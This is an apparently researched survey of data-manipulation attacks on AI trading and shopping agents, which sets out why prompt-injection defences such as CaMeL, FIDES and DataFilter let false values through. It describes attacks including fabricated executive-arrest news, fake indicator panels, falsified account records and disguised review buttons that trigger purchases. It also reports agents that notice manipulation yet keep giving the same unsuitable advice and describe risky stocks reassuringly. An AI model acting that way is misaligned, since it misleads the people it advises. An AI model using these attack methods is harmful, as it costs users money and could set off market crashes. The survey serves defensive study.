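Developers often judge a recommending agent by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which measures how well a ranked list agrees with experts' grades. For a list of n items,

DCG = Σₖ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1), for k = 1 to n

NDCG = DCG / IDCG

where rel(k) is the grade of the item in position k, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible list. The logarithm gives less weight to items lower down. The first counts in full, the second at 63% and the third at 50%.

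Suppose experts give their top grade of 3 to Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde, Amazon and Simon Property, a real-estate company. A list of Verizon, Procter & Gamble and Linde gets a perfect NDCG of 1, and so does a list of Amazon, Simon Property and Linde. The first list suits a cautious investor, but the second includes two stocks over that investor's risk limit, Amazon and Simon Property, which both have a true risk score of 4. The lists get the same score because the NDCG formula doesn't include the investor's risk tolerance.

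Much the same thing happened in the experiment. The experts' grades for risky and defensive stocks were similar, and Wu and colleagues used the same grades for every investor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged an NDCG of 0.744 with clean data and 0.723 with manipulated data. Across the seven models, the average ratio of manipulated to clean scores ranged from 0.99 to 1.25, so some models appeared to do better with manipulated data. In a small trial with retail products, the agent made an unsuitable recommendation in every turn but kept 97% of its clean quality score.

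Adjusting the grades to each investor didn't solve the problem. *Conv-FinRe* defines relevance by a utility calibrated to each user. Wu and colleagues tried a simpler version that blended the experts' general ranking with a ranking by safety. Scores with manipulated data were still 96% to 124% of those with clean data. If a risky stock only gets a lower grade, a good position in the ranking or a good stock alongside it can make up for that.

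The researchers then set the grade of every unsuitable stock to zero. In the example above, only Linde, in third place on the cautious investor's second list, would keep its grade, and the list's score would fall from 1 to 0.23. By this measure, the models retained only 51% to 74% of their clean scores. The method requires the true risk scores. Researchers have these in a test, but a company whose monitor uses the same false feed as its agent would calculate a misleadingly high score.

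### Noticing the manipulation without acting on it

The agents had more reason to doubt these numbers than a headphone rating, because their training covers companies as well known as Tesla, but they rarely used that knowledge. Across 1,840 manipulated turns in *Sell Me This Stock*, 80% of the risk scores that agents cited were exact copies of the false values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed a problem in about 2% of its turns but still made the same recommendations.

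The researchers also added a step in which the model compared the tool's data with its own knowledge. One frontier model flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns, but its recommendations were no more suitable overall. When the researchers asked the agent to verify its own answer, it consulted the same false data and found nothing wrong. ToxicBench's agents had a similar problem when a second query returned the same falsehood. Better detection can't help an agent that already flags nearly all the manipulation, unless something outside the model uses the warning to block the recommendation or fetches the correct score.

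Stronger models didn't do better. In the seven-model round, Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest rate of unsuitable advice and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest. Claude also described high-risk stocks in reassuring language 69% of the time, compared with 14% for Qwen. Wu and colleagues suspect that models that follow instructions closely also follow their tools' data more closely, but the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show the cause.

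### Fabricated news and prompt injection compared

*Fake News, Real Crashes*, by Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena, studies trading rather than advice. It uses the term "information injection" for any fabricated content that an agent takes as evidence, including persuasion and selective reporting as well as false data.

The attacker in this study can only post in public, for example on X or an investors' forum. The main agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, receives a stock's price and technical indicators, its current position, its available cash and a news feed. It decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. An attack succeeds if it changes the action or the number of shares. The study covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. In 150 runs with no attack, the agent never changed its original decision.

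| Type of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| False fact, such as the arrest of a chief executive | 79% |
| Fake panel of market indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| Selective evidence | 53% |
| Claims about market sentiment | 51% |
| All fabricated information | 62% |
| Prompt injection | 14% |

Two false reports, one that the chief executive had been arrested and one that the finance chief had admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Orders to ignore the trading policy mostly failed. The comparison slightly understates how well prompt injection works, because a quarter of those attempts tried to misuse tools and the agent had none. Excluding those attempts, prompt injection succeeded 16% of the time.

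Counting any change as a success might also make random disruption look like control. In a separate test built around events such as takeovers and regulators' decisions, 87% of successful attacks pushed the agent in the intended direction, compared with only 52% for vague stories about sentiment.

Most of these payloads are prose, so the 62% isn't a success rate for altered numbers. The fake indicator panel is the direct evidence on structured data, but even it mixes numbers with words. The published example gives a value of 18 for the relative strength index, a momentum measure that runs from 0 to 100 and that many traders read as a buying signal when it is low. Most of the panel's other readings are words, such as a "strengthening" trend, and it ends with the phrase "a high-probability long opportunity", meaning a good chance to buy. The researchers also added the panel to the news feed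 and left the agent's real indicators in place, so the agent had two conflicting readings. Altering the indicator feed itself would have left the agent with only the false one.

### The same panel, before and after a decision to buy

The panel changed the agent's decision 65% of the time on average, but the rate was 91% when the agent was about to hold and 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena argue that a fake signal can easily prompt a trade when the agent had planned none, but can't outweigh real indicators that support a purchase.

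Another, simpler explanation is that the panel recommends buying, so an agent that is about to buy can follow the advice without changing its decision. The study would count this as a failed attack even if the agent fully believed the advice. A panel that recommended selling might have worked much better against the buyers and worse against the holders. The two groups also cover different companies, with ten stocks in the first and five in the second, so some of the gap may come from the stocks.

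False reports of an executive's arrest or resignation didn't have this limitation. Overall, the false facts changed 69% of decisions to hold and every decision to buy. In another test, none of the attacks had a measurable effect on an agent that already owned the stock, because it was going to sell even without the false bad news.

An agent's sensitivity therefore depends on its situation as well as on the field. An attacker who knows what the agent plans to do can choose a falsehood that will change that plan, much as the seller of C can profit from knowing the user's rating threshold. Testing from a single starting position can make the same agent look immune or helpless, depending on the position.

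### Small changes in wording, larger models and teams

The success of a false fact depended heavily on how it was presented. When the researchers removed the source or the signs of urgency from a report of a chief executive's arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the central claim stayed the same. Calling the reports unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. Each of these tests used one stock and five runs per wording, so they are better evidence of which cues matter than of how much each one matters. An agent that ignored these cues would miss genuine breaking news, which has them too.

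The agent checked which company a story was about. A false report naming one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time. Placing the false report among 240 other headlines made no difference.

Larger models gave uneven protection. Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on five stocks, with three runs each.

| Model | False facts | Fake panel | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
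| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 45% |

They conclude that GPT-4o can spot a panel that contradicts the real indicators. But they tested the panel in only 15 trials per model. It succeeded in three trials with GPT-4o-mini, none with GPT-4o and nine with GPT-5, so the results don't show that larger models resist false indicators. All three models are also well behind current ones.

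The comparison between models also depended on how the fabricated items were presented. In most of the experiments, an explicit marker identified the fabricated item as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked item, so it would have seemed immune in a test that used only those. When the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed, they changed Claude's decision 46% of the time and the decisions of the other three models in that test in 60% to 72% of trials.

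Dividing the work among several agents helped in some arrangements. The researchers tested three, using eight stocks and five runs of each attack.

| Arrangement | All five attacks | Fake panel |
|---|---|---|
| Single trader | 75% | 88% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% | 28% |
| Three specialists report to an aggregator, then trader | 9% | 3% |
| Three analysts debate, then trader | 74% | 78% |

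The false story appeared in at least one agent's report in every run, so none of the teams filtered it out. In the team with an aggregator, the trader received a hedged summary that set the story beside the real indicators, and usually declined to act. In the debate team, the analysts discussed the story for two rounds, and the trader took their agreement as confirmation. Without an attack, the aggregator team made the same choices as the single trader on all eight stocks, so its resistance wasn't just a general tendency to trade less.

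The panel's 3% depends on at least one specialist receiving accurate indicators. If someone altered the indicator feed, the specialists would all be comparing analyses based on the same false numbers.

### Falsified prices and account records

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) placed a fake tool server between a trading agent and its sources of prices and social media posts. The server returned genuine data until a chosen date, so it would have passed any test before then. After that date, it supplied invented prices with matching posts.

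In one scenario, the server falsely reported a crash on 22 October and a full recovery the next day. The agent bought heavily during the crash, then sold everything to lock in its gains. Both decisions would have been reasonable if the prices had been real. The sale depended on the purchase, because the agent could only take profits on shares that the false crash had led it to buy, so a test of either day alone would have missed the sequence.

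An agent also learns about its own account from records and tool results, and Yan and colleagues falsified both. In one attack, they added invented transactions to the file that stores the agent's holdings, so that the agent appeared to have sold some stocks and bought others. In another, they changed the reports the agent received after each action, including its positions, completed orders, cash and profits.

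False account data can do harm even when every market price is correct. If a report falsely says that a purchase failed, the agent may buy again, end up with twice as many shares as intended, and base later decisions on that wrong position. This is more likely to cause lasting harm than the memory effects in *AgentDrift*, because the extra shares stay in the account after the false reports stop. Across their attacks, Yan and colleagues found that a small change to one component could lead to extreme concentration in a few stocks, runaway exposure and large losses.

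It is hard to say how large those losses would be in practice. The study replayed only October, using a technology-heavy group of about 100 large Nasdaq stocks and giving each agent $5,000. It left out trading fees and the difference between expected and actual trade prices. The results of a separate attack, which added fake news without changing prices, show that one month of data supports only limited conclusions.

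| Agent | News feed | Return over the month | Average share of largest holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own steps | none | 7.8% | 26% |
| Chooses its own steps | genuine | 11.6% | 43% |
| Chooses its own steps | fake | 5.3% | 41% |
| Follows fixed stages | fake | 5.8% | 13% |

Fake news cut the first agent's return to about half of what it had made with genuine news, but it still made money. The return with genuine news comes to 280% when projected over a year, which is not a realistic expectation. Yan and colleagues suggest that working in fixed stages partly protected the other agent. Its holdings were smaller and more varied, but the researchers compared it with the first agent's run on genuine news rather than its own, so the effect of fake news on its returns is unknown.

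Profit is a poor test of manipulation. In Wang and Saxena's two-month trading simulation, victims repeatedly given false reasons to buy ended up an average of $1,309 better off on $10,000 of capital, mostly because one stock, Micron, rose sharply. A monitor that tracked only the account balance would have shown good results even though the attacker controlled the trades.

### Many agents on one feed

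One agent's mistake can affect others through the market. In Lee and Park's pricing simulation, a sentence sent to one firm's agent lowered both firms' profits. The risk grows when many agents read the same falsehood and make the same mistake. Independent errors would largely cancel out, because some agents would buy while others sold.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors remove that protection. If n forecasters have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

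n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a finding that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. In the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. With 400 such forecasters, the figure would still be below 1.5. Adding more agents that think alike adds almost nothing to the variety of opinion.

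Using different models may not restore much of it. Wang and Saxena also cite one study in which stock-price predictions from eight language models moved together, and another in which simulated traders who read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together. In the second study, more capable models behaved more alike.

The researchers then measured the consequences in a simulated market. GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash each sold a whole position after one fake headline, and did the same after a fake press release from 2000 that had cost Emulex, an American technology company, $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. When the researchers filled the market with 400 agents that made decisions the way these models did, the fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

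The researchers also simulated a crash without an attacker, a fall the size of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices dropped deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Accurate data can thus set off the same chain of sales as false data, and checking the original headline would stop only the chain that starts with false data.

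American exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far too fast, but this pause never triggered in 300 simulated headline runs. Automatic halts that didn't wait for a language model, combined with firm loss limits outside the model, prevented the crashes in the headline runs and the extra fall in the other scenario.

Few published designs include such controls. Wang and Saxena audited 15 academic trading designs and found none that both records where a news item came from and checks it against other sources before acting. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven designs had released code, but none of it enforced a loss limit or position cap independently of the model. One of the audited designs has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, so its omissions could easily spread to other people's systems.

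The audit is less informative about agents now trading with real money. None of the seven code releases could place an order, so a hard loss limit would have had nothing to block, and a company building a product on one of them would have to write the order-placing code itself. The ratings also involved judgement, and a language model applying the same criteria disagreed with the human experts on 53% of them. However, the absence of a loss limit is easier to establish than most of what the experts rated.

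The risk in real markets depends on how many agents would make the same trade at the same time. Robinhood, an American brokerage, reported more than 150,000 agent-run trading accounts by September 2026. Its customers can choose which agents to connect, and it is unknown how many of those agents would sell on the same headline.

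## Why defences against injected instructions miss false data

Some defences against prompt injection stop nearly every attack in their developers' tests, but it seems that none of them would have stopped the seller of C.

1. Each defence blocks material that has a certain property, such as containing a command.
2. A false value in a record lacks that property.
3. The defence therefore lets the false value through.

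The second premise carries the weight, and it needs checking for each type of defence.

| Type of defence | What makes it act |
|---|---|
| Detectors and filters | Text that reads like an injected command |
| Marking untrusted text | A command inside the marked text |
| Training models to rank instructions | A low-ranking instruction that conflicts with a higher one |
| Checking actions | An action that doesn't fit the user's request |
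| Fixing the plan in advance | A step that isn't in the plan |
| Tracking data | An untrusted value where a rule demands a trusted one |

The test case is again C's false rating of 4.6, which takes it past the user's threshold.

### Filters, markings and training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small language model to clean tool results before the agent's main model receives them. They observed that injections depend on imperative sentences. Deleting every imperative would also remove harmless ones, such as the items on a to-do list, so the filter also receives the user's request and learns from examples which sentences to cut. It lowered the average success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2%, and the agents did about 1% worse at their tasks. C's record contains no imperative sentences, so even a perfect version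 of DataFilter would return it unchanged.

A stricter filter would also let the false rating through. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes one that checks the format of a tool result and passes on only the data the agent needs. For the headphones, it might remove the title and any sales copy but keep the price and the false 4.6 rating. The rating would stay because a shopping agent needs it, whereas the IT agents that AIOpsShield protects don't need the values in doubt.

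Other defences leave the text in place and try to change how the model treats it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin clearer to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. All three headphone listings come from the shop, so they would all get the same mark, which wouldn't help the model distinguish B's true 4.6 from C's false rating. The listings contain no commands for the model to ignore, and if it distrusted every marked number, it would have no ratings left to compare. Repeating the task might even help C's seller, because it reminds the model of the threshold that C now passes.

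Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's over any in third-party content. The hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but a false rating of 4.6 doesn't conflict with any instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, point out that this training separates instructions from data but gives no protection within the data.

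These defences are usually criticised as unreliable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts how other researchers tailored their attacks to twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Better training might reduce that problem, but C's rating would get through even if the defences caught every injected command.

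### Text that poses as trusted data

Choi and colleagues tested a related attack that also uses data instead of commands. The attacker can write only in places open to outsiders, such as an email or a product review, but imitates the format of the surrounding data. The body of an email might contain the punctuation that normally starts a new record, followed by a colleague's address as the sender. The email program treats this as one message, but the language model may read it as two, with the second from the colleague.

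On a shopping site, the attacker could post a review containing what looks like a "Read More" button, labelled with the identification number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising the reviews would try to open the full review but buy the product instead. This worked against three agents that operate web pages: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission to click, but its message didn't identify the button.

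Against leading agent defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while the disguised data succeeded up to 50% of the time. In the trading study, fabricated information also changed more decisions than prompt injection did (62% versus 14%).

The 50% can't be used as an estimate for a false rating, though, because Choi and colleagues' attack depends on the model mistaking which field a piece of text belongs to. A defender can make that mistake less likely. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, gave each button a random identifier that the attacker couldn't predict, and the attack failed. Random identifiers would not affect the seller of C, who fills in the real rating field and so doesn't need to imitate one.

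### Checking each action against the request

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to audit every tool call before it runs. The order for C passes all three of the audit's checks.

- Is this tool suitable for this assistant? A shopping agent is allowed to place orders.
- Does the action serve the user's goal? The user asked to buy headphones.
- Do the details match the request and the earlier steps? C is a pair of headphones, and the search returned it with a rating of 4.6.

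The auditor receives only a short structured history of the earlier calls, not the raw tool results. This keeps injected text away from it, and the attack success rate fell to 0.65%, with an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks. The auditor also can't inspect the listing, but doing so would not help much because the listing contains the same 4.6. Choi and colleagues argue that auditors that read everything have this problem too, because the agent's action does fit the user's request and only the data behind it is wrong.

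Some defences run the agent a second time instead. One called MELON hides the user's request in the second run and compares the tool calls from both runs. If the agent makes the same call in both, an instruction in the tool results probably caused it. With the request hidden, a list of headphones would not lead the agent to order anything, so MELON would not block the order for C.

AttriGuard comes closer to catching false data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes it as a defence that replays the agent on weakened versions of the tool results and blocks any call that doesn't recur. If the weakened version left out the ratings, the agent might well not order C again, and AttriGuard would block the purchase. But with accurate data it would block the order for B for the same reason. The test can detect that a purchase depends on the ratings, but it doesn't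 check whether they are true.

### Plans written in advance

A stronger approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that selects the agent's actions. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) traces this approach to the Dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in April 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and controls the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools, and its answers are stored in named variables that the privileged model can pass along without reading their contents.

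In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before the system fetches anything, and a special interpreter runs it. A simplified version of the earlier headphones plan might look like this.

```python
listings = search_shop("headphones")
good = [x for x in listings if x.star_rating >= 4.5]
if good:
    place_order(cheapest(good))
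else:
    tell_user("Nothing qualifies")
```

Text in a listing cannot add a line to this program. In the tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent on the same benchmark. The protected agent used nearly three times as many tokens, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

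The program runs exactly as written when C's rating is false. The second line keeps B and C, and the fourth orders C. The run satisfies control-flow integrity as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, because the shop's values only determine which of the plan's existing branches runs.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* measured how much a fixed plan helps. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against a version of CaMeL that operates web pages. That version kept CaMeL's fixed plan but omitted its rules about data, so the results show that the fixed plan alone gave almost no protection.

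### Rules about where a value may go

Those rules support the best objection to the argument. CaMeL's interpreter records which values each variable came from and tags them with their source and who may read them. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy. In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a message and send him a reminder. An attacker who controls the message could supply a different address, and the Dual LLM pattern alone would let the reminder go there. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted message, so a policy can block sending to any address that isn't on an approved list, or require the user's approval first.

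The address needs no accompanying command. *SPA* (2026) describes a plan that follows the user's intended steps but sends a transfer to a bank account the attacker chose. If someone changed the account number on an invoice, a rule that allows payments only to approved accounts would stop the transfer even if nobody knew the number was false. The second premise fails here because the rule checks for untrusted values in a sensitive position, and the false account number is one.

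But the rule works because the user can say in advance whom the agent may pay. The agent can choose from a trusted list of approved accounts without relying on the invoice. In a comparison, the user has asked the agent to choose based on the shop's figures, and there is no approved list of true ratings.

FIDES, a Microsoft system, shows what happens if a designer applies such a rule anyway. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach an integrity label to each piece of data, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When the system combines data, the result takes the less trusted label:

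T ⊔ T = T  and  T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

Under FIDES's basic policy, an action with consequences may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. If the shop's ratings are untrusted, the order for C is too, so FIDES blocks it. With accurate data, it would also block the order for B. If the designer instead labels the ratings as trusted, or allows an untrusted item number, both orders go through. Both 4.6 ratings came from the same feed, so a single label for the feed can't distinguish between them.

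FIDES can use finer labels that record the set of people who could have written a value. A policy might then accept ratings from some sellers and not others. Someone would still have to know which sellers to trust, and because the label only records where a number came from, it can't show that the 4.6 should have been 4.1.

Costa and colleagues also offer a way to relax the strict policy. The quarantined model can answer a question about untrusted data in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and the policy may accept the answer because the data can influence the action by at most one bit. This is a good defence against injected commands, which take far more than one bit to express, but a false rating can change the purchase within that limit. If the question is "Is C rated at least 4.5?", a single false yes is enough to make the agent buy C. Even a free choice among the three listings takes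 only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

Asking the user to approve the order wouldn't expose the error either, because the approval request would describe C as $92 headphones rated 4.6, which matches what the user asked for.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* proposes COBRA, a defence that limits what each branch of a plan may do, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may submit. COBRA stopped every attack in the paper's own benchmark and kept 97% of the comparable system's ability to complete tasks when there was no attack. However, its limits do not establish whether the condition for entering a branch is true. Refusing to rely on untrusted values also has a drawback, because COBRA is designed to ask the user when a decision depends on a fact that only an untrusted source can supply.

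The researchers tried this on 11 tasks in which the request left out a needed value, such as a delivery address. When a simulated user supplied the value, the agent completed 10 of the 11 tasks if the records had not been tampered with. When the user instead told the agent to use the record on file, it stopped without completing any of the tasks. No attack succeeded in either case. It is reasonable to ask users for a delivery address, which they know, but shoppers who already knew the headphones' true ratings would have less need for an agent to look them up.

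Rules can't enforce a user's spending limit if the order contains only an item number and the total appears only on the screen, because the software that checks outgoing requests has no price to compare with the limit. The agent has to read the price from the page, where an advertisement or review might display a different one.

Tags can also get lost when several agents share a task. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent looked up information and another sent messages, with CaMeL protecting each agent separately. The second agent received untrusted text within what it treated as its user's instructions, so an injected command got past CaMeL. A search agent could likewise pass C's rating to a buying agent as if the user had vouched for it. The researchers' fix sends untrusted values through a separate channel with their tags attached. On their benchmark, it lowered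 the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%; the rate without CaMeL was 12.9%. The fix would keep the correct tag on C's rating but would not correct the false value of 4.6.

The original argument therefore holds only with a weaker second premise, which is that a false value either lacks the property a defence acts on or shares it with true values from the same source. The defence then either lets the false value through or blocks the true ones along with it. Payments are easier to protect because it is acceptable to block every recipient who isn't on the list.

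### What CaMeL and the security proofs leave out

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly leave out of scope any harm that goes only from text to text, such as a misleading summary. C's false rating does this kind of harm if a user asks the agent which headphones to buy and then orders them personally. The agent gives a wrong recommendation, and there is no tool call for a policy to block. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that CaMeL tracks where tool inputs come from but does not inspect what the agent tells the user.

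The threat model also excludes some cases where the user has told the agent to act on a document, so following the document is the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment specified in a document, a case CaMeL's designers put out of scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's scoring program wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack. Four separately designed systems had trouble with the same few cases, which the paper interprets as the "semantic limit" of defences that track information.

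*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in simpler designs. Untrusted data can still influence who receives an email and what it contains when the agent's plan is fixed in advance, and it can manipulate the answer a quarantined model gives.

Formal proofs also miss false data, because the definition of security they use covers only injected instructions. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan, under the same controls, but never obeys an instruction in untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if every leak it has would also occur in the reference agent. Dongol checked the definitions and theorems with the proof assistant Isabelle and applied them to 25 example agents.

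The reference agent ignores commands in the shop's listings, but it still has to use the ratings. Given C's false rating of 4.6, it buys C, just as the real agent does, so comparing the two reveals no attack. In any case, Dongol's theory covers only leaks of private information and explicitly excludes attacks that make an agent do something harmful without leaking anything.

According to one of the theorems, if a trusted step removes everything in untrusted content that the model would treat as an instruction, the real agent takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent and is secure under every plan. Dongol suggests that an interface passing only values that fit a fixed schema could meet this condition. Such an interface is meant to pass a record with a number in its rating field, so a false rating would get through and the agent would buy C even though the theorem holds.

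Dongol also proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent is secure if reading untrusted content immediately and permanently removes its access to every tool an injection could call. Removing the ordering tool after the search would prevent the purchase of C, but also every other purchase. A system that refuses everything is trivially secure by this definition, as Dongol acknowledges, so developers have to measure task completion separately.

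### How well any detector could do

A defender could stop looking for commands and look for suspicious numbers instead. How well that can work depends on how much false values differ from honest ones. Let h(x) be the probability density of a value x among honest listings, and f(x) its density among false ones. A detector flags some set of values, S. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of false listings it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest listings it flags. The difference between them is

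TPR − FPR = ∫ₛ (f(x) − h(x)) dx

This is as large as possible when S contains every value that is more common among false listings than honest ones, and no others. The maximum is known as the total variation distance, D, between the two distributions, so

TPR − FPR ≤ D

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The limit applies to any detector that uses only x, however capable its model is, and even if it flags some values at random.

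Suppose honest prices for one type of headphones are spread evenly from $80 to $120, and scammers list fakes at prices spread evenly from $80 to $90 to attract buyers. The honest density is 1/40, or 0.025 per dollar, and the false density is 1/10, or 0.1 per dollar. False prices are more common only between $80 and $90, where the densities differ by 0.075, so D = 10 × 0.075 = 0.75.

To catch every fake, the detector has to flag every listing from $80 to $90, which includes a quarter of the honest ones. Its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the most that a distance of 0.75 allows. If 1% of 10,000 listings are false, it flags all 100 fakes along with 2,475 honest listings.

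| | False listings | Honest listings |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 100 | 2,475 |

Only 100 of the 2,575 flags, or about 4%, are correct. Flagging only prices below $85 would catch half the fakes and flag half as many honest listings, so the share would stay the same. No rule based on price alone can do better, because a false listing is exactly four times as likely as an honest one to have any given price in the range. Half the flags would be correct only if one listing in five were false.

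An agent that skipped every flagged listing would also never buy from the cheapest quarter of honest sellers, the ones a user looking for a bargain wants. If it instead asked the user about each flag, it would interrupt them about 26 times for every fake it caught.

The example favours the defender because the scammers don't adapt. If they spread their prices from $80 to $120 like everyone else, D would fall to 0, and a detector would flag honest and false listings at the same rate. The scammers would then lose the advantage of a low price. The seller of C can match an honest listing without giving up anything, because C's false rating of 4.6 is the same number as B's true rating. A detector that looks only at ratings must flag both or neither.

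The limit leaves room for better evidence, because x can stand for everything the detector has. If the shop kept old versions of C's record, a rise from 4.1 to 4.6 with the number of reviews still at 254 would be hard to explain honestly. The distance between honest and false records would then be larger than the distance between honest and false ratings. The seller could respond by changing the review count too. A trustworthy record of the rating that the seller can't edit would be harder to get around and could bring D close to 1.

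### Benchmarks with the same gap

Developers choose defences partly by their scores on benchmarks, most of which test injected instructions. NTBench, the benchmark in *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes close to testing false data, but its rules exclude such data. Gong and colleagues suspected that models reject attacks that obviously abandon the user's task but accept ones that stay close to it. In their example, a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An attacker could tell the model to print "HACKED" instead, or to write the announcement with a start time of 11 a.m.

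The researchers built attacks of the second kind for ten collections of language tasks and two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and tested seven models. They tried up to three attacks per task on each model and counted a success if any worked. On the language tasks, attacks that aimed at a wrong but plausible answer succeeded more often than standard attacks on every model, by 9 to 36 percentage points. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 3.2% with standard attacks to 36.7%. For attacks that aimed at harmful answers, such as an announcement that included the organiser's private phone number, the success rate against this model was 18.4%.

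These results show that a low score on standard attacks is weak evidence about wrong answers that resemble right ones. However, all the attacks still contain an instruction. The attacker in NTBench may add instructions at a chosen place but may not edit, delete, replace or reorder the original content. The attacker could therefore add a request for 11 a.m. but could not change the 10 in the planning notes to an 11.

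The practical reason for this rule is that the benchmark scores each answer against the original notes, which stay correct. If an attacker edited the notes, a faithful announcement would give the wrong time, and the scorer would need a second, trusted copy to detect the error. An agent at work would likewise need a trusted copy to detect an error in C's record.

*MetaPI* (2026) is a partial exception. Its attacks can present a value as a correction to an outdated record, as a saved preference or as a field that belongs in the surrounding data. One presents the attacker's address as a relocation that the delivery platform has approved. These attacks test how agents handle planted values, but mostly where the user has already determined the correct value. The agent should ignore a stranger's note that changes the user's delivery address, because the stranger has no authority to change it, whereas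 the shop's listing is supposed to be the source for C's rating.

The branch-steering benchmark alters what agents observe, and Choi and colleagues added their disguised data to AgentDojo. Both mainly test attacks aimed at a specific unauthorised action, such as a payment to the wrong account or a click on the wrong button. ToxicBench falsifies ordinary figures, as the seller of C did, but it tested retries and checklists, not the defences in this section. A developer can therefore look up how often AgentVisor stops an injected command, but there is no comparable figure for a false rating.

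## What research on altered tables and meter readings shows

Researchers were testing the effect of altered values long before shopping agents existed. A bank's credit model, for example, makes a decision from a row of numbers and categories. It can't follow instructions, so prompt injection doesn't work on it, and an applicant can mislead it only by changing those values. Studies of such models show how an attacker can find the false value that changes a decision with the least effort. Research on power grids also proves that several false values can agree with one another closely enough to pass a consistency check.

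### Fields are not pixels

Much of the early research on misleading inputs used images. An attacker slightly changes each pixel, and a model mislabels a photo that looks unchanged to a person. Every pixel records a colour, so the total size of the changes is a rough guide to how visible they are.

Rows in a table differ from images in four ways. Fields have types, so a rating is a number while a stock status is one of a few fixed words. The attacker can't change some fields. Some fields constrain others, as when a total has to match the sum of its parts. Changes also differ in how much money, effort or risk they involve for the attacker.

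Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, considered a loan applicant who fills in a form with false information. Few people can tell from a row of figures whether someone has altered it, but a loan officer is likely to check the income more carefully than the number of pets. The researchers therefore gave each field a weight for how closely an expert would look at it, and had the attacker minimise

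‖r ⊙ v‖

where r lists the changes, v lists the weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two field by field. The model's decision has to flip, and the altered row has to stay valid, so an age can't be negative.

Their method, LowProFool, changed neural networks' decisions about 95% of the time on three credit datasets and 86% of the time on a fourth. DeepFool, a method designed for images, succeeded nearly every time and made smaller changes overall, but more of the change was in fields an expert would check. The weights were only a stand-in for an expert's attention, because the researchers calculated them from each field's correlation with the outcome. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) later noted that nobody had tested this measure, or several others like it, against human judgement.

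When an agent buys without human approval, an attacker doesn't have to fool a person such as a loan officer. The attacker only has to consider how much a false value costs and whether any software will reject it.

### The cheapest change that works

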